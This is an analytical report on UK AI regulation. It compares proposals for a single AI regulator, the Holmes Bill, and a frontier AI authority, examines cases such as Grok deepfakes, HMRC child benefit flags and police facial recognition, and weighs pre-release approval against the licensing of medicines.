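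The best argument for the AI Authority is that the Bill would give a public body a legal duty to analyse gaps in AI regulation. In February, Kanishka Narayan was unable to show the Joint Committee on Human Rights any such analysis. The AI Authority would also need fewer staff than a regulator that examined products itself.

The AI Authority could identify gaps in regulation but could not fill them itself. It would have to "ensure alignment" between regulators without any express power to direct them. If it reported that nobody regulated recruitment software, only ministers or Parliament could give someone the job. Holmes describes the Bill as putting principles such as safety, fairness and redress on a statutory footing, which is true in a limited sense. The AI Authority would have to "have regard to" the principles, but the clause places no equivalent duty on regulators or companies.

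The Bill would require ministers to set out some duties on companies in regulations. Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI would need a designated AI officer and would have to allow accredited auditors to audit it. Anyone who trains AI would have to give the AI Authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property they used, and assure it that they had consent to use them. Suppliers would have to give customers warnings and labels.

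These duties cover too many businesses and too few public bodies. They would apply to a florist with a booking chatbot, because the Bill has no exemption for small firms, although it requires the AI Authority to have regard to proportionality. Lord Young of Acton, another Conservative, warned in the June debate that red tape favours large companies with compliance departments over new competitors. The term "any business" would not ordinarily include a police force or a benefits office, though such bodies produced some of the worst cases in the committee's evidence. In *8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate*, Holmes (2025) used a benefit claimant as one of eight examples of people his Bill could help. For that example he relied on the principles and on a separate bill about public sector algorithms from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones.

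The recruitment example shows another problem with the wording. The software firm would have to label its product for its customers, but its customer is the supermarket. The woman whose application the software ranked is not a customer of either business, so the labelling duty might not cover her. The supermarket's AI officer would have to ensure that the business used AI without discriminating, and that duty might help her more.

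Enforcement would depend on ministers. According to an assessment on JD Supra, a website that publishes lawyers' commentary, the Bill has no effective way to monitor compliance or punish businesses that break its rules, although ministers could create offences and fines. Data Protection Report's *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill* (2023) said the Bill seemed to leave important matters to the Secretary of State instead of Parliament. If the government disliked the AI Authority's findings, the Secretary of State could dissolve it without a new Act, after a consultation and with the approval of both Houses.

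Holmes cites an Ada Lovelace Institute finding that 89% of the public support an independent regulator. Lord Clement-Jones described the same figure to the Lords as support for an independent AI regulator "with enforcement powers". As he described it, the poll supports the committee's proposal better than it supports an AI Authority that could not fine anyone unless ministers allowed it to.

The Bill has also lapsed twice. Holmes introduced it in November 2023, and Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024) records peers wishing it well as it went to the Commons on 10 May 2024. The general election ended its progress there. According to Whittaker's *AI Regulations for the UK?*, Holmes reintroduced it with the same text on 4 March 2025. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists only that day's first reading, a formality without debate,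 and the parliamentary session has since ended.

Two years before Holmes's Bill, the Ada Lovelace Institute had proposed a central function backed by more legislation. *Regulate to innovate* (Farmer and Parker, 2021) argued that AI raises some problems in every sector, such as who is accountable for a system that acts without human control, and others that vary between sectors. It therefore proposed that a central function oversee statutory rules for AI in all sectors, while each regulator wrote a code of practice for its own. Regulators would also get more money and formal arrangements for sharing staff and intelligence.

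Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, made a similar case, drawing on his own profession. Law firms that use AI have to consider confidentiality, bias, copyright and automated decisions, and he told the Lords that these issues are "exactly the same" elsewhere. He wanted one set of principles, adjusted for each sector, and preferably a single regulator. Lloyd replied that a single AI regulator in legal services would risk duplicating existing functions. Farmer and Parker's design largely avoids that objection, because the legal regulators would apply the common rules themselves.

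The proposed coordinating body resembles Ireland's new AI Office, which the law firm William Fry describes as an independent body with a board of seven. Ireland's sector authorities investigate and enforce, while the office coordinates them, gives advice and helps them get expertise. William Fry calls its leverage "coordinative, advisory, and reputational". The office can work this way because the EU's AI Act already gives every Irish authority the same binding rules. A British equivalent set up without new rules would coordinate regulators that each enforce a different law.

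The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) found significant gaps in a "diffuse" network of laws and regulators, and called for clearer rights and new institutions. In 2025, the Institute's representative, Michael Birtwistle, asked the committee for stronger existing regulators, which is only part of what the Institute has called for.

### A regulator for frontier AI

A central authority would have little direct control over the companies that build the most powerful models. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, has concentrated on those companies. Its inquiry opened on 13 October 2026 with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). MPs then put that evidence to representatives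 of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. *Guardrails for growth* followed on 18 November.

In that report the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety:

- **Risk thresholds:** nobody has defined how much harm or risk is acceptable.
- **Access:** no public body has a statutory power to examine a model.
- **Verification:** nobody independent has to check what developers claim about safety.
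- **Internal use:** controls are too weak on how developers train, contain and use models before release.
- **Evidence:** a developer can release a model without first proving that it is safe.
- **Incidents:** developers do not have to report them.
- **Power to stop:** no authority can restrict or halt a model's deployment.
- **Irreversible release:** safeguards are too weak for models that nobody can recall.
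- **Liability:** people who suffer harm lack adequate routes to redress.
- **Whistleblowers:** staff who raise concerns lack sufficient protection.

Several of these gaps depend on one another. A power to halt a model is of little use unless the authority also has access to the model, evidence about what it can do, and a threshold for acting. Timing also matters with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) so that anyone can download and run the model. An authority could order the developer to stop distributing such a model, but could not retrieve copies already downloaded. Byrne's committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly release models this way.

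A body with these powers would be a narrower regulator than the one the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposes. It would deal with a few developers, so one specialist team might know all of them well. It would also overlap less with existing regulators. Breeze told the committee that Ofcom values its work with AISI because "we do not have powers into that upstream layer", meaning the models that other companies build their products on.

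Byrne's committee says that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept, and it does not want powers over frontier AI used to settle such political questions. On that principle, ministers would set the thresholds and a regulator would apply them. Alex Sobel, by contrast, suggests that the AI regulator should itself "set policy".

Byrne's committee stresses in its summary that AISI "is not a regulator". It says that voluntary cooperation and access to talent have made AISI's work possible, and that both need protecting and strengthening. That is a reason to give the power to halt models to a separate body, even though AISI already tests them. Aviation separates these roles too. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch looks for the causes of crashes without assigning blame, which encourages pilots and airlines to speak openly, while the Civil Aviation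 Authority enforces the rules.

Separating AISI from the regulator would protect AISI only if developers trusted the separation. If AISI passed every finding to the regulator, developers would have as much reason to be guarded as if the two were one body, but if it shared nothing, the regulator would have to repeat the tests. Legislation would have to set out which findings AISI must share, perhaps only those that show a serious danger.

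Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, would also put AISI on a statutory footing, but his reason is to protect it from ministers. He told the Lords in June that a future government could repurpose or close AISI overnight, even though it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. He had drafted a private member's bill to make AISI an independent statutory body that tests models and advises the government and Parliament. Ministers would then regulate on its advice, if necessary by using delegated powers to amend Acts. As he described it, the bill would not oblige any developer to cooperate. It was not drawn in the ballot that allocates time for private members' bills.

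Peers also disagree about whether voluntary cooperation is enough. Lord Young argued that Anthropic's decision to submit Mythos for testing showed that companies have a commercial incentive to be safe. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, said that Anthropic had chosen not to release the model to the public, but that a more profit-driven company might choose differently. Some evidence suggests that cooperation has been incomplete. UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance* reports that in 2024 the Commons science committee was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not given AISI's predecessor access to models before deployment.

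The most serious objection is that Britain might lose its access to frontier models if it passed a law. On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He told the BBC that the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and then "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He thought that legally requiring independent testing before release would be counter-productive, and that no country could pass such a law alone. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) had already described AISI as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

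Byrne answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The disagreement is about how a developer would respond to such terms, and there is little direct evidence. Lord Black of Brentwood, who chairs the News Media Association, told the Lords in June that the competition regulator had just imposed binding requirements on Google's search business. Google stayed in Britain and announced that it would give publishers worldwide more control over the use of their work. But Google already had a large British search business to protect. A company with a new model could launch it elsewhere first and bring it to Britain months later, which would hurt British users and cost the company much less than leaving.

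The government has itself sought some compulsory powers. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. A discretionary power is less demanding than a rule that every developer must submit every model. The clause is still in tension with Reynolds's warning, because a developer that objected to compulsory inspection might respond to it in the same way.

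A regulator for frontier AI would also miss much of what concerns the Joint Committee on Human Rights. The supermarket's recruitment software may run on an ordinary model several generations old, and a police camera or a benefits algorithm may not use a frontier model at all. Byrne's committee accepts that no single approach is enough. It suggests that, alongside targeted regulation, the UK may need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. A frontier regulator could operate alongside those measures but could not replace them.

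### The proposals compared

The table compares the Joint Committee on Human Rights' plan with the three alternatives. The row on frontier AI is based on the assumption that one regulator would hold the powers Byrne's committee finds missing.

| Proposal | Scope | Powers | Timing of control | Relation to existing regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single AI regulator | AI in every field, with stricter duties for higher risks | Codes of practice, transparency requirements and sanctions; probably approval of high-risk systems | Throughout the AI lifecycle, including before release | They apparently keep their powers; the Bill would have to settle who leads |
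| Existing regulators with more money and coordination | Whatever falls within each regulator's remit | The powers each regulator already has | Mostly after deployment | They stay in charge and cooperate by agreement |
| Light central authority, as in the Holmes Bill | AI in every field, with most duties on businesses | Gap analysis, monitoring and accreditation of auditors; penalties only if ministers create them | Records of training data, labels at the point of supply, and audits; no prior approval | They keep enforcement; the authority aligns them but cannot direct them |
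| Regulator for frontier AI | The most capable models and their developers | Access to models, safety evidence, incident reports, and power to restrict or halt deployment | From training and internal use onwards | They continue to regulate uses; AISI continues to test models |

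## Whether existing laws and regulators leave real gaps

Which of these designs the UK needs depends partly on how much harm existing law covers. The committee believes the law leaves serious gaps, while ministers prefer to close gaps one at a time. A gap can mean that no law forbids what an organisation did, that nobody enforces the law in time, or that several bodies each deal with part of a problem and none is responsible for the whole. Parliament or ministers would have to make any missing law, and fixing weak enforcement takes money or stronger powers. Only divided responsibility calls for a coordinator. Five cases from the committee's inquiry show how often each failure occurs, although one of them may not involve AI.

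### Grok and standalone chatbots

In early January 2026, reports spread that people on the social network X were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make and share sexualised deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. X then said it had taken steps to deal with the problem.

Ofcom had clear authority over X. The Online Safety Act requires services on which users see one another's content to take proportionate steps to keep illegal intimate images and child sexual abuse material away from users, and to quickly remove any they learn of. But xAI also offers Grok as a separate service, where users interact only with the chatbot. Ofcom (2026) explained in a statement of 3 February that the Act covers such a chatbot only if it searches multiple websites or databases or can generate pornography. Ofcom could consider whether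 standalone Grok's age checks kept children away from pornography, but it could not investigate the service for creating illegal images.

Other laws did apply. Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent was already a crime, even if AI had made the image. In 2025 Parliament passed an offence of creating or requesting such an image, but ministers did not bring it into force until 6 February, after the Grok images had appeared. The ICO also opened an investigation into X and xAI, which covers how xAI developed Grok as well as how people used it.

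Three weeks later, Kanishka Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that such gaps were a "theoretical possibility", although Ofcom had already encountered one.

The government has since accepted that the gap exists. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers the power to close it, and according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, this power applies to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content. On 8 December ministers opened a consultation on how to use the power. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that they are asking how to close the gap rather than whether to, and that they propose a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee. In *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport acknowledges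 that two chatbots posing a similar risk can face different rules. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027 and regulations will follow later that year, so the gap will have stayed open for at least about a year after Ofcom described it.

Parliament has also created new crimes. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* reports that the 2026 Act bans making or supplying "nudification" tools, which produce fake intimate images of real people. *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a government factsheet, describes an offence covering AI models "optimised to create" child sexual abuse material. Such models were previously legal. These offences suit tools built for the purpose. A general chatbot is less obviously "optimised" to produce abuse material just because some users can get it to do so.

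Enforcement has been slow even where the law was clear. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), updated on 14 October, lists the case as still open after nine months. Ofcom found that some accounts could reach pornography without an age check, a fault not directly related to the Grok reports. X fixed it, and Ofcom then narrowed the case to X's duties over illegal content. Ofcom has not decided whether X broke the law. If it decides that X probably did, it must issue a provisional notice and hear the company's reply before it can impose a fine of up to 10% of X's qualifying worldwide revenue.

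In serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to block a service in the UK. But Griffiths (2026) explained in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a Lords committee, that even a temporary order requires much the same evidence as a full one. He suggested that Parliament might let Ofcom order urgent interim action itself. In September, Ofcom (2026) told technology firms that within weeks they would need measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

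The Grok case supports the committee's argument because a regulator with authority over AI in every field could have investigated standalone Grok from the first day, without waiting for ministers to extend another regulator's remit. It would still have had to give xAI a fair hearing, so it might not have reached a decision any sooner. Poor coordination does not seem to have caused these problems, since Ofcom and the ICO were in close contact throughout.

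The coming regulations will deal with illegal content, but some of the harm chatbots do comes from legal content. Kevin Fong told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about an American eating disorders charity whose chatbot advised people on restricting calories and measuring their body fat with callipers. Such advice can be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder, but giving it is not a crime.

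Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he knew of no UK organisation that regulates disinformation that is legal, though an EU law covers it. He also said that Parliament had deliberately left content that is legal but harmful to adults out of the Online Safety Act. This gap results from a political choice about free speech, and a new regulator could not close it unless Parliament changed its mind.

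### Child benefit and travel records

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) used travel data to flag families who seemed to have left the UK, and stopped their child benefit. Mary-Ann Stephenson of the EHRC said in oral evidence that 63% of the flagged families had not left permanently, but she did not name a source for the figure.

A small flaw in the records can produce an error rate this high, because few families who go abroad emigrate. Suppose 100,000 families on child benefit go abroad, of whom 1,000 emigrate and 99,000 come home. If the records lack the return journeys of 1.7% of those who come home, the system will flag about 1,700 families wrongly and 1,000 correctly, so about 63% of its flags will be wrong.

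Stephenson offered the case as an example of AI, but the errors she described could have happened without it. Some families might have returned across the Irish land border, and others had not flown. A simple program that looked for a departure with no matching return would wrongly flag both groups. If HMRC used such a program, a regulator responsible only for AI might have had no authority over it. The case would then support Narayan's argument that the law should deal with a harm whatever technology causes it.

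Existing law already applied to HMRC's decisions to end child benefit. Data protection law requires organisations to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate. As a public body, HMRC must also comply with the Human Rights Act and the public sector equality duty. Parents can ask HMRC to reconsider a decision and then appeal to a tribunal. The ICO could investigate the data, and the EHRC could investigate discrimination in Great Britain, but a separate equality commission is responsible for Northern Ireland, where families are especially likely to travel through the Republic.

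All these bodies would normally act after a family had lost its money. The failure came earlier, when HMRC relied on records that could not show whether people had come back. It could have checked a few hundred flagged families by hand before stopping anyone's payments, and a 63% error rate would have been obvious. No outside body was specifically responsible for making sure it did. Stephenson suggested that areas such as social security "might need some additional regulation or support", which could equally mean an AI regulator or a regulator for the benefits system.

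### Live facial recognition

Stephenson told the committee that live facial recognition was first used in 2016, and complained in February 2026 that the government was only then looking into regulating it. General law applied throughout those ten years, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in *Bridges* that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully. The force's policies gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras, and it had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

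*Bridges* shows that existing law can restrain the police, but slowly. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man, brought the case over two deployments of facial recognition, in 2017 and 2018, and won more than two years after the later one. Under the ruling, forces could use the technology again without a new Act if they wrote better policies, and each force has been writing its own.

Several bodies oversee police use of the technology. The ICO enforces data protection law against the police, the EHRC can enforce the equality duty, and a Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner reviews police practice but cannot order forces to stop. None of them sets a single binding standard for all forces on when to use the cameras, whom to look for and how accurate the software must be.

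Stephenson also cited a November 2025 Home Office report on the software that searches for matches in the police national database. The false match rate reached 9.9% for black women. Ellen Lefley told the committee that the software was 100 times less accurate for black women than for white women, which would put the rate for white women at about 0.1%. These figures concern searches of stored images, so they do not show how often live cameras misidentify passers-by. Stephenson added that police in London had used live cameras much more in areas with larger ethnic minority populations. Better software would not change that, because the police choose where to use the cameras.

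In December 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a specific legal framework for police use of facial recognition, and sought views on a new body to oversee it. Such a body could set the missing standard for all forces, leaving the committee's proposed AI regulator less to do in policing. Shops that scan their customers' faces would fall outside the new body's remit and remain mainly a matter for the ICO.

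Responsibility is less clear for systems that guess what people feel. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the committee that Network Rail and Transport for London were piloting technologies that try to infer sensitive states such as emotion and attention. He thought these technologies were a problem whether or not they were accurate. When Alex Sobel asked the regulators who oversees such systems, William Malcolm of the ICO answered only the part of his question about AI agents. The ICO could act if a system processed personal data, but a system that measured a crowd's mood without identifying anyone might fall outside its remit.

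### Personal data inside trained models

Developers train foundation models on huge amounts of text and images from the internet, much of it about identifiable people and collected without their knowledge. Sobel asked Malcolm whether the law could hold developers to account for this. Malcolm answered that data protection law applies to AI as it does to any other technology. Developers have to assess the risks to people's privacy, and if they rely on a "legitimate interest" in the data instead of consent, they have to show how they weighed that interest against people's rights.

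The law is harder to apply once the developer has trained the model. Suppose a model learns from a newspaper archive that includes a report of a woman's bankruptcy. During training, each passage slightly changes billions of numbers inside the model. The developer can delete the report from its stored data, but it can't remove the bankruptcy from the model by finding and deleting a single number. Malcolm acknowledged that this raises a question about how to apply the right to deletion, and suggested that "blocks, safeguards and filters" might be a way to do it.

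Each remedy has drawbacks. Retraining the model without the report would be the most reliable, but would cost far too much to repeat for every request. Researchers have developed ways to adjust a model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains. A filter that stops the model from discussing the woman is cheap, but the information may still be in the model, and a differently worded question may bring it out. The filter may also block harmless answers about other people with the same name.

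Deletion would not help if the model made the information up. Fong described a Norwegian man who asked a large language model about himself. The answer stated that he had murdered two of his three children and tried to kill the third. It had his town right and his children's ages roughly right, but the crimes never happened, so there was no report of them to delete. He needed a correction, and Fong said the company had given him little response. In the UK, someone in his position could complain to the ICO that the data was inaccurate, or might sue for defamation, but neither route guarantees that the model will stop repeating the claim.

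The ICO has had difficulty regulating foreign companies that scrape data. In 2022 it fined Clearview AI, an American company that had collected billions of photographs of faces online, more than £7.5 million. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025, more than three years after the fine. The ICO's investigation of xAI is a more direct test of whether the regulator can hold a foundation model developer to account.

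The main problem is that existing law is unclear, rather than that a law is missing. Parliament could specify what counts as deleting data from a model, or the ICO could do so in guidance and defend its view in court. A new regulator might bring more technical expertise, but the ICO would still enforce data protection law.

Training data is also the best example of why regulators need to coordinate. Data protection law requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need, but Malcolm warned that using less data sometimes makes a system more biased. A company that trains facial recognition on a small set of mostly white faces protects the privacy of the people it leaves out, but its software then fails to recognise many of them. The ICO is responsible for privacy and the EHRC for discrimination. Malcolm said the ICO needs to understand the trade-off, and the ICO has published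 guidance on bias, but no single body has the authority to decide the balance for both regulators.

### Private companies

The Human Rights Act does not bind most private companies, but Stephenson argued that equality law, data protection law and some of Ofcom's duties protect many of the same rights. Most private uses of AI that worried the committee's witnesses therefore fall under at least one existing law.

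The case of the Uber Eats driver whom facial recognition software locked out of work shows that existing law can cover a harm caused by AI and still be hard to use. Stephenson said the software was worse at recognising black faces. Despite the limits of the Human Rights Act, the driver had a claim against a private company under equality law, but he did not know where to complain, short of going to court. Uber Eats settled the case in 2024, which helped him but produced no ruling that other workers could rely on.

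Existing laws still don't cover some unfair decisions. Suppose a landlord's software marks down applicants with old, cheap phones because tenants with such phones have been late with rent in the past. The people it rejects would mostly be poor, and poverty is not a protected characteristic under the Equality Act. They would have no discrimination claim unless the pattern also disadvantaged a protected group, such as disabled people. Data protection law would entitle them to see their own data, but they could lose the full safeguards for automated decisions if a human reviewed the decision. Extending the Human Rights Act to landlords would not clearly solve this either. An AI Act could solve it if it required companies to justify the factors their systems use.

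Malcolm thought the legal standard for transparency was right, but that technology companies had to do more to meet it. He said chatbots' warnings about their answers vary widely, as do companies' disclosures about how they build their models. This is a failure of enforcement or effort, and it falls within the ICO's existing remit where personal data is involved.

*Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026) proposes mandatory bias assessments for high-risk systems and a "reverse burden of proof" for victims of algorithmic discrimination. The Equality Act already puts that burden on an employer, but only after the claimant has shown facts that a rejected applicant often cannot get. If the employer had to prove from the start that its system was fair, it would need test results from the software company and would have a good reason not to buy the system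 without them. Parliament could change the burden of proof without creating a new body, although somebody would still have to bring the claim.

### Malcolm and Birtwistle

Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the UK regulates AI, but "only incidentally and not well". Three months later, Malcolm told it that the ICO has "sufficient powers to intervene". Both can be right, because Birtwistle was describing the whole system and Malcolm only one regulator's powers over personal data.

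Birtwistle meant by "incidentally" that regulators deal with AI only when it touches something else they regulate. The cases above support this. The ICO can investigate Grok because its makers process personal data, and Ofcom can investigate it only where people share or search for content, or where it produces pornography. This arrangement works well when an AI system causes a familiar harm in a regulated field, but badly when a design change, such as stopping a chatbot from searching the web, takes a product outside the law without making any difference to the victim.

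His strongest evidence that regulators do the job badly concerns their funding. A regulator may have all the powers it needs but too little money to use them often. Stephenson said the EHRC's budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, which she called a 35% cut over ten years. The government had promised to talk to regulators before its spending review about the capacity they would need for AI, but she said it had not done so with the EHRC.

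Birtwistle also said that ministers had replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority with a former Amazon executive, and that the authority had then dropped its investigation of Microsoft and OpenAI. This example is weaker than his others because the timing does not prove that one caused the other. The authority said that Microsoft had not gained control over OpenAI, so merger rules did not apply. If that was correct, the episode is better evidence for his point about incidental regulation, since competition law could reach the partnership only if it counted as a merger.

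Birtwistle argues that much of British regulation depends on there being a responsible person. The state licenses doctors, drivers and financial advisers. A doctor who gives dangerous advice can lose the right to practise, but a chatbot that gives the same advice has no licence that could be revoked. Better enforcement of existing law would not solve this, because the rules for professionals were written for people.

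But Parliament has already dealt with it for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company, rather than the person in the driving seat, is legally responsible for how the car drives. Birtwistle cited the Act as a model for AI legislation because it sets up institutions first and leaves detailed standards for later. It also shows that Parliament can move responsibility from a human to a company in one sector without an AI regulator. Doing the same for medicine, law, finance and teaching would take several more Acts or one general Act.

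### Surveys of the gaps

In July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, where Birtwistle works, published the best-known survey of the gaps, *Regulating AI in the UK*. It found that large parts of the economy had no regulator for AI or only partial coverage. Its examples included recruitment, employment, education, policing, and government work such as administering benefits and detecting tax fraud. Birtwistle gave the committee much the same list in October 2025, so his evidence updates the survey but does not independently confirm it.

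The survey predates the Online Safety Act, the Data (Use and Access) Act and the Crime and Policing Act. Those laws closed some gaps in online safety and gave the ICO stronger powers of investigation, but they did not create a regulator for recruitment or benefits, so the survey is still useful on those subjects. Because it examines regulators' remits, it can't show how often the lack of a regulator leads to harm.

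An official survey would be stronger evidence, and the Commons science committee asked the government for one in the same year. Narayan had not seen one by February 2026. The December consultation on chatbots examines the gaps in only one Act, and the ten gaps listed by Liam Byrne's committee concern frontier AI, so neither covers the uses in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey.

### What a new regulator would close

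Some gaps are beyond serious dispute. The government accepts that standalone chatbots can fall outside the Online Safety Act. No regulator is specifically responsible for overseeing AI in recruitment or the benefits system. The EHRC and the ICO can act on discrimination or misuse of data in both fields, but they must also cover the rest of the economy.

The other possible gaps are more debatable. Police use of facial recognition has no single binding standard, but ministers could set one without creating a general AI regulator. Data protection law applies to foundation models, but the ICO has yet to establish how far it can enforce people's rights over a trained model. Equality or data protection law covers most harm by private companies. The people neither law protects are hard to count because few would know they had lost anything.

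A new regulator with authority over all AI would help most in fields that have no regulator and with products that do not fit an existing regulator's remit. It could demand information about recruitment software without waiting for a complaint, and a company could not avoid its oversight by removing web search from a chatbot. It might also settle conflicts between privacy and fairness in training data, if the Bill gave it authority over the ICO and the EHRC on such conflicts.

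A statutory AI regulator would do much less about HMRC's travel records, which may have involved no AI, or about disinformation that Parliament chose to leave legal. It would not necessarily be quicker than Ofcom or better funded than the EHRC. The five cases support the committee's complaint about coverage more strongly than its complaint about coordination, because in most of them the regulators knew about the problem but were short of legal authority, money or time.

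## Whether a regulator should be able to stop an AI system before it is used

No regulator had to approve Grok, HMRC's use of travel records or the police's facial recognition cameras before they affected anyone. The committee wants high-risk AI to need approval first, while ministers prefer to act mostly after release. Their disagreement depends partly on how much anyone can learn about an AI system in advance.

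### What regulators can do before release

On 4 February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti asked the EHRC, the ICO and Ofcom whether any of them could give or refuse prior approval for a new AI product. Mary-Ann Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the EHRC could not. William Malcolm said the ICO had no such regime and "no veto as such". Andrew Breeze did not answer for Ofcom, but the Online Safety Act contains no approval requirement, though it does make platforms assess the risks before they significantly change a service. Breeze estimated that Ofcom regulates around 150,000 online services, so it could not realistically examine every new feature before its release.

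Malcolm qualified his answer because data protection law requires organisations to consult the ICO before they start some high-risk processing. An organisation planning such processing must first assess its effects on people, and must consult the ICO if it concludes that a high risk would remain despite its safeguards. The ICO then has up to eight weeks, or fourteen in complex cases, to give written advice, and it may use its enforcement powers if the plan would break the law. But an organisation that considers its safeguards good enough does not have to consult the ICO, so the supermarket in the recruitment example could proceed without doing so if it decided that its recruiters' supervision dealt with the risk.

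The ICO also tries to influence products informally. Malcolm said that working with developers when they start designing a product is among the most effective things it does, and that it has run a sandbox for five years. This helps companies that want to comply, but a company that expects awkward questions can choose not to take part.

Three weeks later, Chakrabarti asked the minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether anyone had to meet conditions, such as an impact assessment or a declaration of compliance, before deploying AI. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he had no single answer covering every regime. His one clear example was the set of conditions on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act. Organisations must follow these conditions, but nobody has to confirm that they have done so before the decisions begin.

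### The comparison with medicines

Chakrabarti had compared AI with medicines, which companies may not sell without approval. Breeze recalled that after ChatGPT appeared, people proposed competing analogies, including fire and electricity. Narayan preferred the comparison with the internet. If AI is more like electricity or the internet, it has too many uses to suit licensing, and regulators should watch the fields where it does the most harm.

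The Joint Committee on Human Rights calls AI a general-purpose technology in the opening of its report, and it still recommends prior approval. These positions are consistent. Nobody needs a licence to sell steel, but an airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified the design. The fact that AI is general-purpose is a reason not to license all of it, but doesn't settle whether some products made with it should need approval.

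Medicines approval works because the regulator has a narrow question to answer. A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and usually on animals. It then needs permission from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) to try the drug on people. Early trials look for a safe dose, and later ones compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The MHRA uses the results to decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated condition, dose and group of patients. The company has to apply again if it wants to sell the drug for another disease or makes an important change to it.

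Checks on a drug continue after approval because trials can miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of including no cases. Doctors and patients therefore report suspected side effects after the drug goes on sale, and the MHRA can suspend or withdraw the drug's licence.

Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, went on sale in Britain in 1958 without any official check of its safety. In 1963 the government set up an expert committee with no legal powers, and drug companies promised not to market new products against its advice. Parliament replaced this voluntary system with compulsory licensing under the Medicines Act 1968. The AI Security Institute (AISI) now has a similar role for AI, but developers have made a weaker commitment. They let AISI test their models, but no general agreement obliges them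 to hold a model back if it objects.

A foundation model has no obvious equivalent of a drug's target condition, clinical trial and fixed product. The maker of a blood pressure drug can state who should take it and what should happen when they do, but a model's developer cannot list everything customers will ask it to do. Testers can run thousands of trials on a model, but good results on one task are weak evidence of how it will perform on another. A model that summarises letters well may still rank job applicants unfairly.

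An AI system also keeps changing after approval, whereas a medicine on sale has the same ingredients as the one tested in its trial. A developer may replace a model several times a year and adjust its filters or background instructions overnight, while customers adapt it with their own data. Requiring fresh approval for every change would delay fixes to known faults, but if no changes needed approval, people would soon be using only versions the regulator had not assessed.

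### Approving uses instead of models

Most of these difficulties are smaller if the regulator approves a particular use. The Joint Committee on Human Rights distinguishes AI that performs one task from AI built on a foundation model, and the first kind is much more like a medicine. A product that ranks applicants for shop jobs has a stated purpose and affects a known group of people, even if it contains a foundation model. The committee headed the relevant part of its report "Prior approval for high-risk activities", which suggests it had uses in mind, although the passage Rijo quotes refers to systems.

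A trial of such a product could be quite small. The ranking software in the earlier example selected 26% of the men and 14% of the women. In a sample of 200 men and 200 women, those rates would give about 52 men and 28 women, a gap that chance would produce in fewer than one test in a hundred. The firm would need two ordinary things, a record of each applicant's sex and a sample that resembles the people who apply to the supermarket.

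The regulator could approve a plan for updates, in which the firm would list the changes it expected to make, the tests it would run after each one, and the results that would oblige it to stop. Medical device regulators in the UK, the United States and Canada published joint principles for such plans in 2023. Routine updates would fall within the plan, but swapping one foundation model for another might need a new application.

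People may still use an approved product for a purpose its approval does not cover. Doctors, for example, may prescribe a drug for a condition outside its licence, but they take on more responsibility when they do. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses a general AI system for a high-risk purpose takes on the legal duties of a supplier of high-risk systems. A supermarket that used an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants would therefore have to test it or stop using it that way.

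Approving AI systems by use leaves a large gap, because it depends on somebody declaring the use. When a teenager treats a general chatbot as a therapist, neither the teenager nor the developer declares that use. Approval by use also does not suit dangers that come with the model itself, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, which is why Liam Byrne's committee wants an authority that can halt models.

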